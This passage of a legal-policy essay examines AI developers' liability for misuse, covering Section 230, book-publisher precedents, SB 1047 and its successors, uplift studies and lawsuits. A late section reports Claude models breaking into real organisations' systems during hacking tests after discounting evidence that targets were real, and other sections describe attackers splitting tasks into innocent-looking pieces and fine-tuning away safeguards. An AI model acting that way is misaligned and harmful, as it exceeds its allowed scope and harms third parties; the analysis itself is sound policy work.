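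A company has no protection for content it helped to create. Many courts ask whether it "materially contributed" to whatever made the content unlawful, and the answers depend heavily on the facts. Roommates.com had protection for an open text box in which people described the roommate they wanted, but not for a search system designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. When a man complained that a Google search result wrongly suggested he had been involved in an indecency case, Google had protection because it had only removed spaces and changed the font in somebody else's text. The site Accusearch had none because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, which it then sold.

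A chatbot's answer is hard to place among these cases. The training text came from other people, the user wrote the request, and the model predicts likely words by the same process whatever the subject. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines against claims over automatically suggested search terms, a more limited form of text prediction. But a chatbot also composes sentences that nobody else wrote, sometimes containing "facts" that nobody else asserted. One group of scholars, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, put AI products on a spectrum between a search engine that retrieves and a "creative engine" that Section 230 is less likely to cover. The law professor Eric Goldman raised another possibility, reported in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), that the law will treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

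No court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content as of October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August client alert, still treats the question as open and describes several decisions by one federal trial court on closely related issues. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts. But in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the court thought a platform might lose its protection if its AI tools enhanced or rewrote advertisements. It left the question of how much the tools had contributed for later fact-finding.

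Developers have not been eager to force a ruling. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation grounds and never invoked Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. Invoking Section 230 may also now help a developer less. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. In Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Mike Masnick called this a huge deal because the law had been valuable mainly for ending bad cases as early as possible.

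This matters for SB 1047 because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. If the law treated a model's answers as somebody else's information, a developer could have used Section 230 to defend against a suit by California's Attorney General over those answers. The developer would have had a weaker argument if the suit concerned a failure to test the model, and hardly any if the model had carried out the attack itself. The defense seems likely to succeed for a bare list of links but to fail for a plan that a model composes in its own words. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* recounts that a German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries as an expression of Google's own business activity. That ruling has no force in the United States.

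### A mushroom encyclopedia and a murder manual

Section 230 does not apply to printed books, but American courts have protected most of them anyway. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became so ill they needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States but had neither written nor edited the book.

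The Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam. It held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The judges feared that a different rule would discourage people from sharing ideas. They distinguished aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. They also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product.

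Under that reasoning, a model's output could fall into either category. An essay about fungi resembles a book, while code that runs a pump is more like the compass. The decision also supports developers less than it seems to, because Putnam was passing on another company's text, while a developer's own system writes the answer. The mushroom hunters also complained that the information was wrong, whereas victims of a chemical attack would complain that a model had given the attacker accurate information.

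*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) concerned accurate information. In 1993, a contract killer murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. To get a ruling on free speech alone, Paladin conceded for the sake of argument that it had intended to attract and help criminals and had known they would use the book. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the manual.

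The court limited its ruling, explaining that in most cases a publisher would not lose its protection merely because it could foresee, or even knew, that somebody might misuse the information. Congress drew a similar line in 1999, when it made it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to help in a violent federal crime or knows that the pupil intends this. Both rules protect the author of a chemistry textbook.

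Of the comparisons in the debate, the one to books probably helps the bill's opponents most. The law has usually required intent, or something close to it, before holding anyone liable for harm caused by information, while SB 1047 would have required only carelessness. A developer could have argued that the First Amendment protects a model's answers as it protects a manual. Plaintiffs dispute this, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on one who has done so in federal court. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University plan the attack.

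### Reading the exception phrase by phrase

The drafters of SB 1047 did not want developers held responsible for information anyone could find in an encyclopedia. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* noted that linking a user to the Wikipedia page for uranium would not have counted under an earlier draft, which covered only harm that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. In the final text, which AGORA reproduces, the exception applies when the information a model gave someone is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives.

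The exception covers "information" a model provides, not actions it takes. If a model describes a flaw in a power company's software, and the same description is on a public website, the exception applies. If the model uses the flaw to shut down the grid, the exception does not apply, even if every step came from a public manual. Computer code is harder to classify because it is text that can also be run. A program already on a public site is presumably public information. A new program that applies a well-known technique is a harder case, because the program itself is not public.

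The word "otherwise" means that the information has to be available independently of the model's answer. Suppose a user posts a covered model's answer on a forum and a second person acts on the post. The forum is literally a source other than a covered model, but the information became public only because of the model, and the Attorney General could have relied on "otherwise" to argue that the exception did not apply. The clause also sets no date, but a developer could hardly have defended itself with a textbook published a month after the attack.

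The exception would have covered information that was "reasonably publicly accessible." That includes information on a free website but not in a classified file. A journal article that costs $40, an out-of-print book held by two university libraries and a leaked document on an obscure forum are less clear cases. The word "reasonably" would have let a court consider how much time, money and effort it takes to get them.

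The August amendments added the words "an ordinary person" to the exception. Calvin explained that the exception should not apply to information that only people with highly specialized skills can access.

The "sources other than a covered model" include books, websites and smaller AI models that fall below the bill's thresholds. thezvi therefore read the clause as counting every model that existed in August 2024 as another source.

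That last phrase would have widened the exception over time. The bill's $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation, while the cost of reaching a given level of ability tends to fall. Each year, cheaper models outside the bill would have been able to answer more questions, and the exception would have covered those answers. A company could also train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model is not a copy of the large one, so it does not seem to fit the bill's definition of a derivative. The exception could then have covered the large model's answers because the small model gave them too, unless a court relied on the word "otherwise" to prevent this.

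The drafting mistake about cheap fine-tuning, described in the discussion of cars, would have produced a stranger result. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy of a covered model that someone had fine-tuned for a few dollars was not a derivative. Anyone who stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model this way and posted the result would therefore have created a public source "other than" the original. Developers would have had a better excuse the easier their safeguards were to remove. It is hard to believe a court would have accepted this.

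Companies also argue that information was already public where no statute includes that exception. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", as quoted in Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

### Scattered papers and clear explanations

The hardest problem is information that is public in pieces. The parts of a procedure might be spread over 60 technical papers, all free online. Few people could tell which papers matter, notice where they contradict each other and turn them into a sequence of steps. A model might do all of that in plain English.

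In the discussion that produced the YouTube teacher, one participant worried that courts think of an ordinary person as someone who knows little more than that ice makes roads slippery. That standard would have left much basic knowledge about computers outside the exception. Another participant answered that the test is what people can obtain, not what they already know, and that models outside the bill can explain nearly anything to them. On this view the exception is broad, and a covered model would have to do something close to original intellectual work before its developer was at risk.

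The second participant was right that the word in the bill is "accessible". But Calvin used almost exactly the case of the scattered papers as an example of what the exception does not cover. He wrote that if a model synthesized obscure virology papers as an expert would, and someone used the result to assemble and release a biological weapon, this would be a critical harm. His reading seems better to me, mainly because courts prefer interpretations that give every word some effect.

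If the test were only whether people could open a web page, the words "ordinary person" would add almost nothing, because anyone can open a page that a virologist can.

A commenter on the guide by thezvi agreed that the exception was narrow and considered this a defect. He argued that ordinary people are bad at writing computer viruses, so the exception would not protect a model that writes them, even though plenty of human experts already can. He feared that the bill would in effect outlaw any capable model that people could jailbreak, even one that did far more good than harm. He suggested exempting whatever a human expert could find out, perhaps only for cyberattacks. This much larger exception would have covered much of the expert help for novices that most worried the bill's supporters.

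Even if the exception did not apply, a developer could have been liable only if the model had materially enabled the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. One supporter of the bill suggested, as a rough guide, that a model would probably meet the standard if it cut the cost of making a weapon by a factor of 100. Halving the cost probably would not be enough, because a determined terrorist would have paid double.

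### Three answers under three laws

SB 53, California's narrower successor to SB 1047, became law on September 29, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists its exception for public information among the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Unlike SB 1047's exception, this one does not mention an ordinary person or use the word "reasonably".

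New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, took a different route to the same wording. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no exception for public information. It had a rule about human wrongdoers instead. Harm that a person inflicted with a model's help counted against the developer only if three things were true:

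- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols

The New York State Senate (2026) then printed an amendment that replaced the whole article and copied California's exception almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

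The differences show up when the same answers go through each text.

| The model's answer | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from a free encyclopedia | Excluded | Excluded | No exclusion, but hardly a substantial factor |
| Expert papers, gathered and explained for a layperson | Probably not excluded | Excluded only if a public source has something substantially similar | Depends on how much the answer helped and how probable the misuse was |
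| An answer that a free smaller model also gives, and no other public source does | Excluded | Not excluded | No exclusion, but the developer could argue that its model made no difference |

The encyclopedia fact is an easy case under every version of the exception. For the expert papers, SB 53 looks at what the text contains rather than who can understand it. If one public paper sets out the entire procedure and the model repeats it, the exception applies, even if no layperson could follow the paper. If the model collects the steps from 60 papers, no single source has them in a similar form. The exception may or may not cover a plain-English version of one difficult paper, since it has the same content in a different form.

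A smaller model could count as an alternative source of information under SB 1047, which excluded only covered models and their derivatives. SB 53 excludes every foundation model, which it defines as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A free chatbot that runs on a laptop can meet that definition, in which case a developer cannot cite it as an alternative source. A specialized model trained only on protein data might not meet it, and could still count.

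SB 53's wording closes the gap that distillation would have opened, and it stops developers from using one another's models as an excuse. It may be unfair to a developer whose model gave an attacker only information that a free model would have given him, though that developer can still argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to the harm, which SB 53 also requires. Chatbot-written web pages will cause trouble under either text, because it may be impossible to tell where their information came from. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws, so in practice their exceptions affect which dangers developers have to assess and report.

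### What models add to the internet

How much these exceptions matter depends on how much a model tells people that they could not have found themselves. Researchers call this uplift, and usually measure it by giving one group the internet and another group the internet plus a model. The two bills imply slightly different comparisons. Under SB 1047, the first group would also need access to small models. Under SB 53, it would need to have no general AI model at all, which is becoming difficult to arrange because search engines put AI summaries above their results.

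Two early studies that shaped the debate over the bill used models that are now long out of date. In January 2024 the research organization RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. About a dozen teams of three spent up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks planning a hypothetical attack, some with a model and some with only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. With so few teams, though, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

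OpenAI published a larger experiment the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts with access scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Opponents of SB 1047 could fairly cite both studies as evidence that the models of the time added little, and supporters could answer that the bill was about later models.

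By 2025 the developers' own results looked different. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with the model scored 63 percent. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, and released it with those protections in place. In July OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic kept the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The companies were assessing their own products, which gives them a motive to find little danger, and Anthropic's trial measured written plans, not anyone's ability to carry them out.

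Two studies from February 2026 suggest that this distinction matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with comparable expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

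The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory attempting harmless tasks that resemble parts of work with viruses. Of those with models, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. By pooling the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable benefit. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

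If both results hold up, models help novices much more with written work than with laboratory work. The result on written work suggests that a good deal of information on the internet was not accessible, in Calvin's sense, to an ordinary person. Under SB 1047, a developer sued over such information would probably have lost the argument that the exception applied. The laboratory trial would then have helped the developer argue that the model had not materially enabled the harm.

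## Lawsuits and liability laws about AI misuse

Since 2024, bereaved families and injured people have sued several AI developers. The outcome of each case depends partly on whether a chatbot is more like a car, a book or a therapist. Judges have had less freedom to avoid such questions than researchers, who can study how much a model adds to what is already on the internet without deciding what kind of thing it is.

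### A chatbot with design defects

An early and important ruling came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app in which people chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that the app was defective and that her son had believed its characters were real. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court (2025) in Orlando, Florida, let nearly all of her claims continue. As in the Hyundai and Kia litigation, this early ruling did not establish that anyone was at fault.

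The companies argued that Character.AI was a service and not a product. If Conway had agreed, the product liability claims would have ended. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, a rule that had helped the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia. Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, including the lack of an age check, the lack of any way to report problems and the characters' humanlike manner, but not for her claims about the ideas the characters expressed. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver.

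This division is harder to apply to misuse. Suppose a chatbot gives a poisoner working instructions, and the victims argue that the developer should have trained it to refuse. That is an objection to the design, but the design caused harm only through words, and the developer would answer that the victims are really suing over information. Conway faced a similar difficulty because Sewell had also been exposed to harmful conversations. She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. If other judges accept that reasoning, plaintiffs can reframe many complaints about a chatbot's answer as complaints about the safeguards that failed to block it.

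The companies' other main defense was the First Amendment. They compared the app's characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway let Character Technologies defend its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had once allowed to argue on behalf of young male customers. But she thought the companies had hardly explained how a chatbot resembled a video game. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt, in a 2024 case, about whether a company that leaves decisions to a language model is making an expressive choice. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage".

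Free speech advocates criticized this part of the order. FIRE, a civil liberties group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, and that the model's output transmits their expression. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank AEI, called the outcome unfortunate. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), partly blamed the companies for defending the listeners' rights without making clear who was speaking.

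FIRE's argument could protect a developer from claims about a model's words, but it fits badly with the toolmaker analogy. A threatening letter written on a word processor is the customer's own work, so we don't hold the software's maker responsible for it. A developer that calls its model's answers its own expression is claiming to be at least partly their author.

Conway also applied the component rule, which protects the motor manufacturer in Ng's analogy. Google said it had not supplied any part of Character.AI. Conway agreed that a company does not become a component supplier merely because someone else uses technology similar to what it has made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, along with computing infrastructure without which the app could not have existed. If true, that could count as substantial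 participation in a defective design, so Conway let the claim proceed. Her point about public technology may reassure researchers who publish a method, but it is less reassuring for open-weight developers, because a product built on a downloaded model contains the model itself.

For the negligence claim, Conway applied a broad Florida rule that people who create a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others must take precautions against it if they are in a position to control it. She found that Garcia had alleged both conditions. The control condition would matter a great deal in a suit over an open-weight model, because the developer can control the risk before release but has little power over it afterwards.

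Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could hear the evidence or an appeals court could review the order.

### Users who attacked other people

In *Garcia*, the user was also the victim. Several later suits concern users who harmed someone else, so they are closer to the cases that worried both sides in the SB 1047 debate.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California. The estate alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product and reinforced the son's delusion that his mother was plotting against him. The widow suing over the shooting at Florida State University alleges instead that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack. OpenAI responded in that case that the information was widely available, which makes the chatbot sound more like a search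 engine or a library. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian* (2026) also reports a suit by the state of Florida against the company and a criminal investigation over the shooting.

The largest group of cases comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Families began suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California that spring. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims after more plaintiffs joined in September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new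 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026). The provincial government has since also sued.

The plaintiffs' case depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. Michigan Public (2026) describes one complaint, which alleges that an automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team reviewed the conversations and urged managers to tell the authorities, and that the company's leaders decided against it. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI already knew of earlier attacks people had planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, but accepts that it banned the account, that the shooter opened a second one, and that it did not alert the police. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

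When a company is accused of knowing about a dangerous customer and telling nobody, a therapist is a better analogy than any of the products in the SB 1047 debate. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realizes, or should realize, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which might mean warning the victim or calling the police.

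OpenAI could argue that its position differs from a therapist's. A therapist has a professional relationship with a limited number of patients, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction or vent their anger. A conversation about shooting people also may not identify a victim, and a company that reported every such conversation would send the police to the homes of many harmless people. These are good arguments against a duty to read and judge every conversation, but they are weaker if the safety team had already flagged this account and recommended calling the police.

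OpenAI's first defense has been that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss. OpenAI says that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) adds that much of the evidence about what caused the shooting is also there, beyond a California court's power to demand it. The institutions OpenAI lists might also have prevented the attack, and the company would presumably bring them up in any court.

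On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the public release of the shooter's conversations with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She set aside for separate treatment those with "tactical advice and operational guidance" about weapons. OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that stops companies such as email providers from disclosing their users' messages. ChatGPT is hard to compare to an email provider, which carries messages from one person to another, because the other party to a ChatGPT conversation is OpenAI's own system. Corley found only that OpenAI had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT, and she has not ruled on whether the company was negligent.

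Eight deaths from gunfire would probably not have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047. The plaintiffs rely on ordinary negligence law, which supports Wiener's 2024 claim that people could already sue, but it is still unknown whether they can win.

### What the developer of a hosted model can see

OpenAI could flag the shooter's account because it ran the model on its own servers. Developers' misuse reports show more of what developers can do when they host their models, though they choose which cases to publish.

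In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort them, sometimes for more than $500,000. The criminal used the model for much of the technical work and for help deciding which data to take and how much to demand. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new automated filter for this kind of activity, and shared technical details that could help others recognize the attacker.

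In November 2025, Anthropic described a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. By the company's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent and claimed to be testing a client's defenses. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations it identified.

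In both cases the developer could see a pattern across many requests, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected when they proposed that anyone hosting a model should monitor it. But its control was far from complete. It stopped the extortionist only after 17 victims, and a banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

If either attacker had run an open-weight model on private computers, its developer could not have seen the misuse or banned the attacker. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers, but a careful criminal can avoid those companies.

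Monitoring also gives plaintiffs some of their best evidence. The Tumbler Ridge families quote a safety team's recommendation that would not exist if OpenAI had never looked for violent users. As with crash tests, punishing companies only for dangers they knew about would reward those that did not look. A duty to take reasonable care avoids this problem if courts are willing to find a company careless for not looking.

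### A break-in that nobody asked for

In all of these cases, someone did wrong with the model's help. In 2026, several developers admitted to incidents in which no one had misused the model. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists four in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests, and notes that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May.

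In September, Anthropic explained its cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. The models pursued their tasks against real systems and discounted evidence that the environment was real. Anthropic called this behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it.

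The toolmaker's argument applies only when one party makes a tool and another misuses it to harm a third. Here the only users were Anthropic's testers, who wanted a harmless exercise, so blaming the user would mean blaming the developer. Suppose a demolition company tells a trainee to practice on a condemned house but gives directions to the wrong street, and the trainee tears down a family's home. The company cannot defend itself by blaming the trainee for misusing the bulldozer.

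The testers did tell the models to attack something, so a defender of the analogy could call this an accident with a dangerous tool, like a bullet that leaves a shooting range because somebody forgot to build the wall. That fairly describes the setup mistake, which ordinary negligence law can deal with. But unlike a bullet, the models had some evidence about where their attack was going, and they discounted it. To prevent a repetition, a developer has to fix the network and also train the model to stop when a target looks real.

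These break-ins fell far short of a critical harm under SB 1047, but the bill's clause on autonomous crime anticipated them.

### Laws on disclosure and laws on harm

Since Newsom's veto, legislatures have passed some laws that make developers publish what they are doing, and have passed or considered others that change who can win a lawsuit.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) mainly requires disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and issue a report with each new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

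The law imposes no general duty of reasonable care and gives victims no claim for damages. Only the Attorney General can enforce its penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered, and 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators cut the penalty from $10 million to meet opponents' concerns and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

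SB 53 still requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company promised to isolate its hacking tests from the internet and did not, the state could fine it without proving that anyone was hurt. The law also expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs lose nothing by it. They might quote the legislature's statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", though this is a statement of purpose and creates no duty.

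SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but Anthropic found no concealment in its four break-in cases. Developers probably would not have had to report the break-ins, as Anthropic described them, or the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

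New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not give victims a new right to sue either.

California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a suit over a break-in like Anthropic's, the developer could not use the defense that the model had acted on its own. However, the law creates no new grounds for suing. A defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or should share the blame with somebody else. For example, a developer sued over a terrorist attack can still argue that the terrorist was to blame.

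Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let victims, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. The classification matters because companies can try to end product claims by calling an app a service, as they did before Conway's order in *Garcia*.

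Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works, what its limits are and how it is meant to behave. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The reasoning resembles the rule in *Webb* that a supplier may sometimes rely on an expert buyer. It makes sense for a doctor who can check a model's advice, but it doesn't apply to a criminal who wants the harm.

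A bill in Illinois would go further for the kind of disaster SB 1047 addressed. Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would shield developers of the most expensive models from liability for critical harms, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. A developer whose carelessness helped someone injure 200 people could escape lawsuits that it would face if 90 had been injured, so the bill would reduce liability for carelessness where it did the most damage. Supporters can argue that no company could pay for the larger disaster anyway, and that public safety reports are worth having. Gun makers' federal immunity does not require safety reports, but it also does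 not increase with the number of victims.

| Law or bill | Effect on liability for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No new claim; existing claims preserved | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No new claim | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 316 | Removes the defense that an AI acted autonomously | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Would create federal product liability claims | Introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025 |
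| RISE Act | Would protect developers when professionals use their systems | Introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would shield developers from claims over catastrophic harm | Before the Illinois Senate in spring 2026 |

The two federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

### Ball and Piper on lawsuits

Ball and Piper, who had disagreed over SB 1047, both returned to liability in 2025. Ball is wary of lawsuits because of their effects on other industries. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he writes that American judges and scholars in the mid-20th century moved responsibility for product injuries away from contracts and toward strict liability, hoping companies would compete to be safe. Ball calls the result a failure. By his account, childcare centers and towns struggled to get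 insurance, medical malpractice insurance costs rose 30 percent a year for a time, and some vaccine makers left the market.

Ball worries that juries must decide hard questions about causation that experts dispute. His main example is the weedkiller Roundup. A groundskeeper who developed cancer won $289 million, later reduced to $21 million, from its manufacturer, although the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency considered Roundup's active ingredient an unlikely cause of cancer. About 154,000 other suits followed. Juries would face similar questions in many AI misuse cases, where they would have to judge what an attacker would have done without the model.

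His historical account is a better argument against strict liability than against the reasonable care that SB 1047 required, and he says that negligence is the more lenient standard. After publication, he corrected the essay to acknowledge that the 1998 Restatement had already replaced strict liability for defective designs with a test closer to negligence.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball accepts that tort law probably already applies to AI, and calls doing nothing the riskiest course for the industry. He considers two compromises. Developers could submit to a specialist regulator in return for limits on their liability, or earn protection by following best practices set by the industry or a standards body. He also sketches a more novel system in which AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and business customers, dividing the risk according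 to the job, so that a florist would get easier terms than a hospital. Developers who took part would be protected from tort claims.

A reader objected that contracts don't settle the question SB 1047 had raised of what a negligent developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Ball had suggested that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but nobody would negotiate on their behalf. He conceded that his system would not suit catastrophes. For those he looked to narrow technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, because he thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks however much a lawsuit might cost. If he is right, liability has to be combined with other rules, as Weil also concluded when he proposed compulsory insurance.

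In her 2025 essay for The Argument, Piper wrote that if AI companies were liable when their models helped users commit crimes, she suspected they would "work quite hard" to prevent it. The reports on Claude Code suggest that developers of hosted models could do more, such as noticing patterns of misuse sooner and keeping banned users out. Her argument is weaker for open-weight developers, who might respond to liability by not releasing their models.

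Piper's readers also raised objections. One asked whether chatbots had talked people out of suicide, and whether more people would die if companies made chatbots refuse to discuss it. Another feared that developers would stop models from answering medical questions. A third pointed out that a person who tells a friend to bet on black is not liable when the ball lands on red. The first two objections describe a real danger of broad liability, since courts hear from the people a chatbot harmed and seldom from those it helped. They are weaker against a law limited to critical harms, because almost nobody benefits from help with a nerve agent. The third is a reason to apply the same standards to models as to people, which is close to what Piper proposed.

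One of those readers complained of "regulation-by-casino", and Ball had also likened the system to a casino, where a few plaintiffs win fortunes and most get nothing. Much of the disagreement is about who should define reasonable care, and when. In a lawsuit, a jury defines it after someone has been hurt, while under Ball's second compromise a standards body would define it beforehand.

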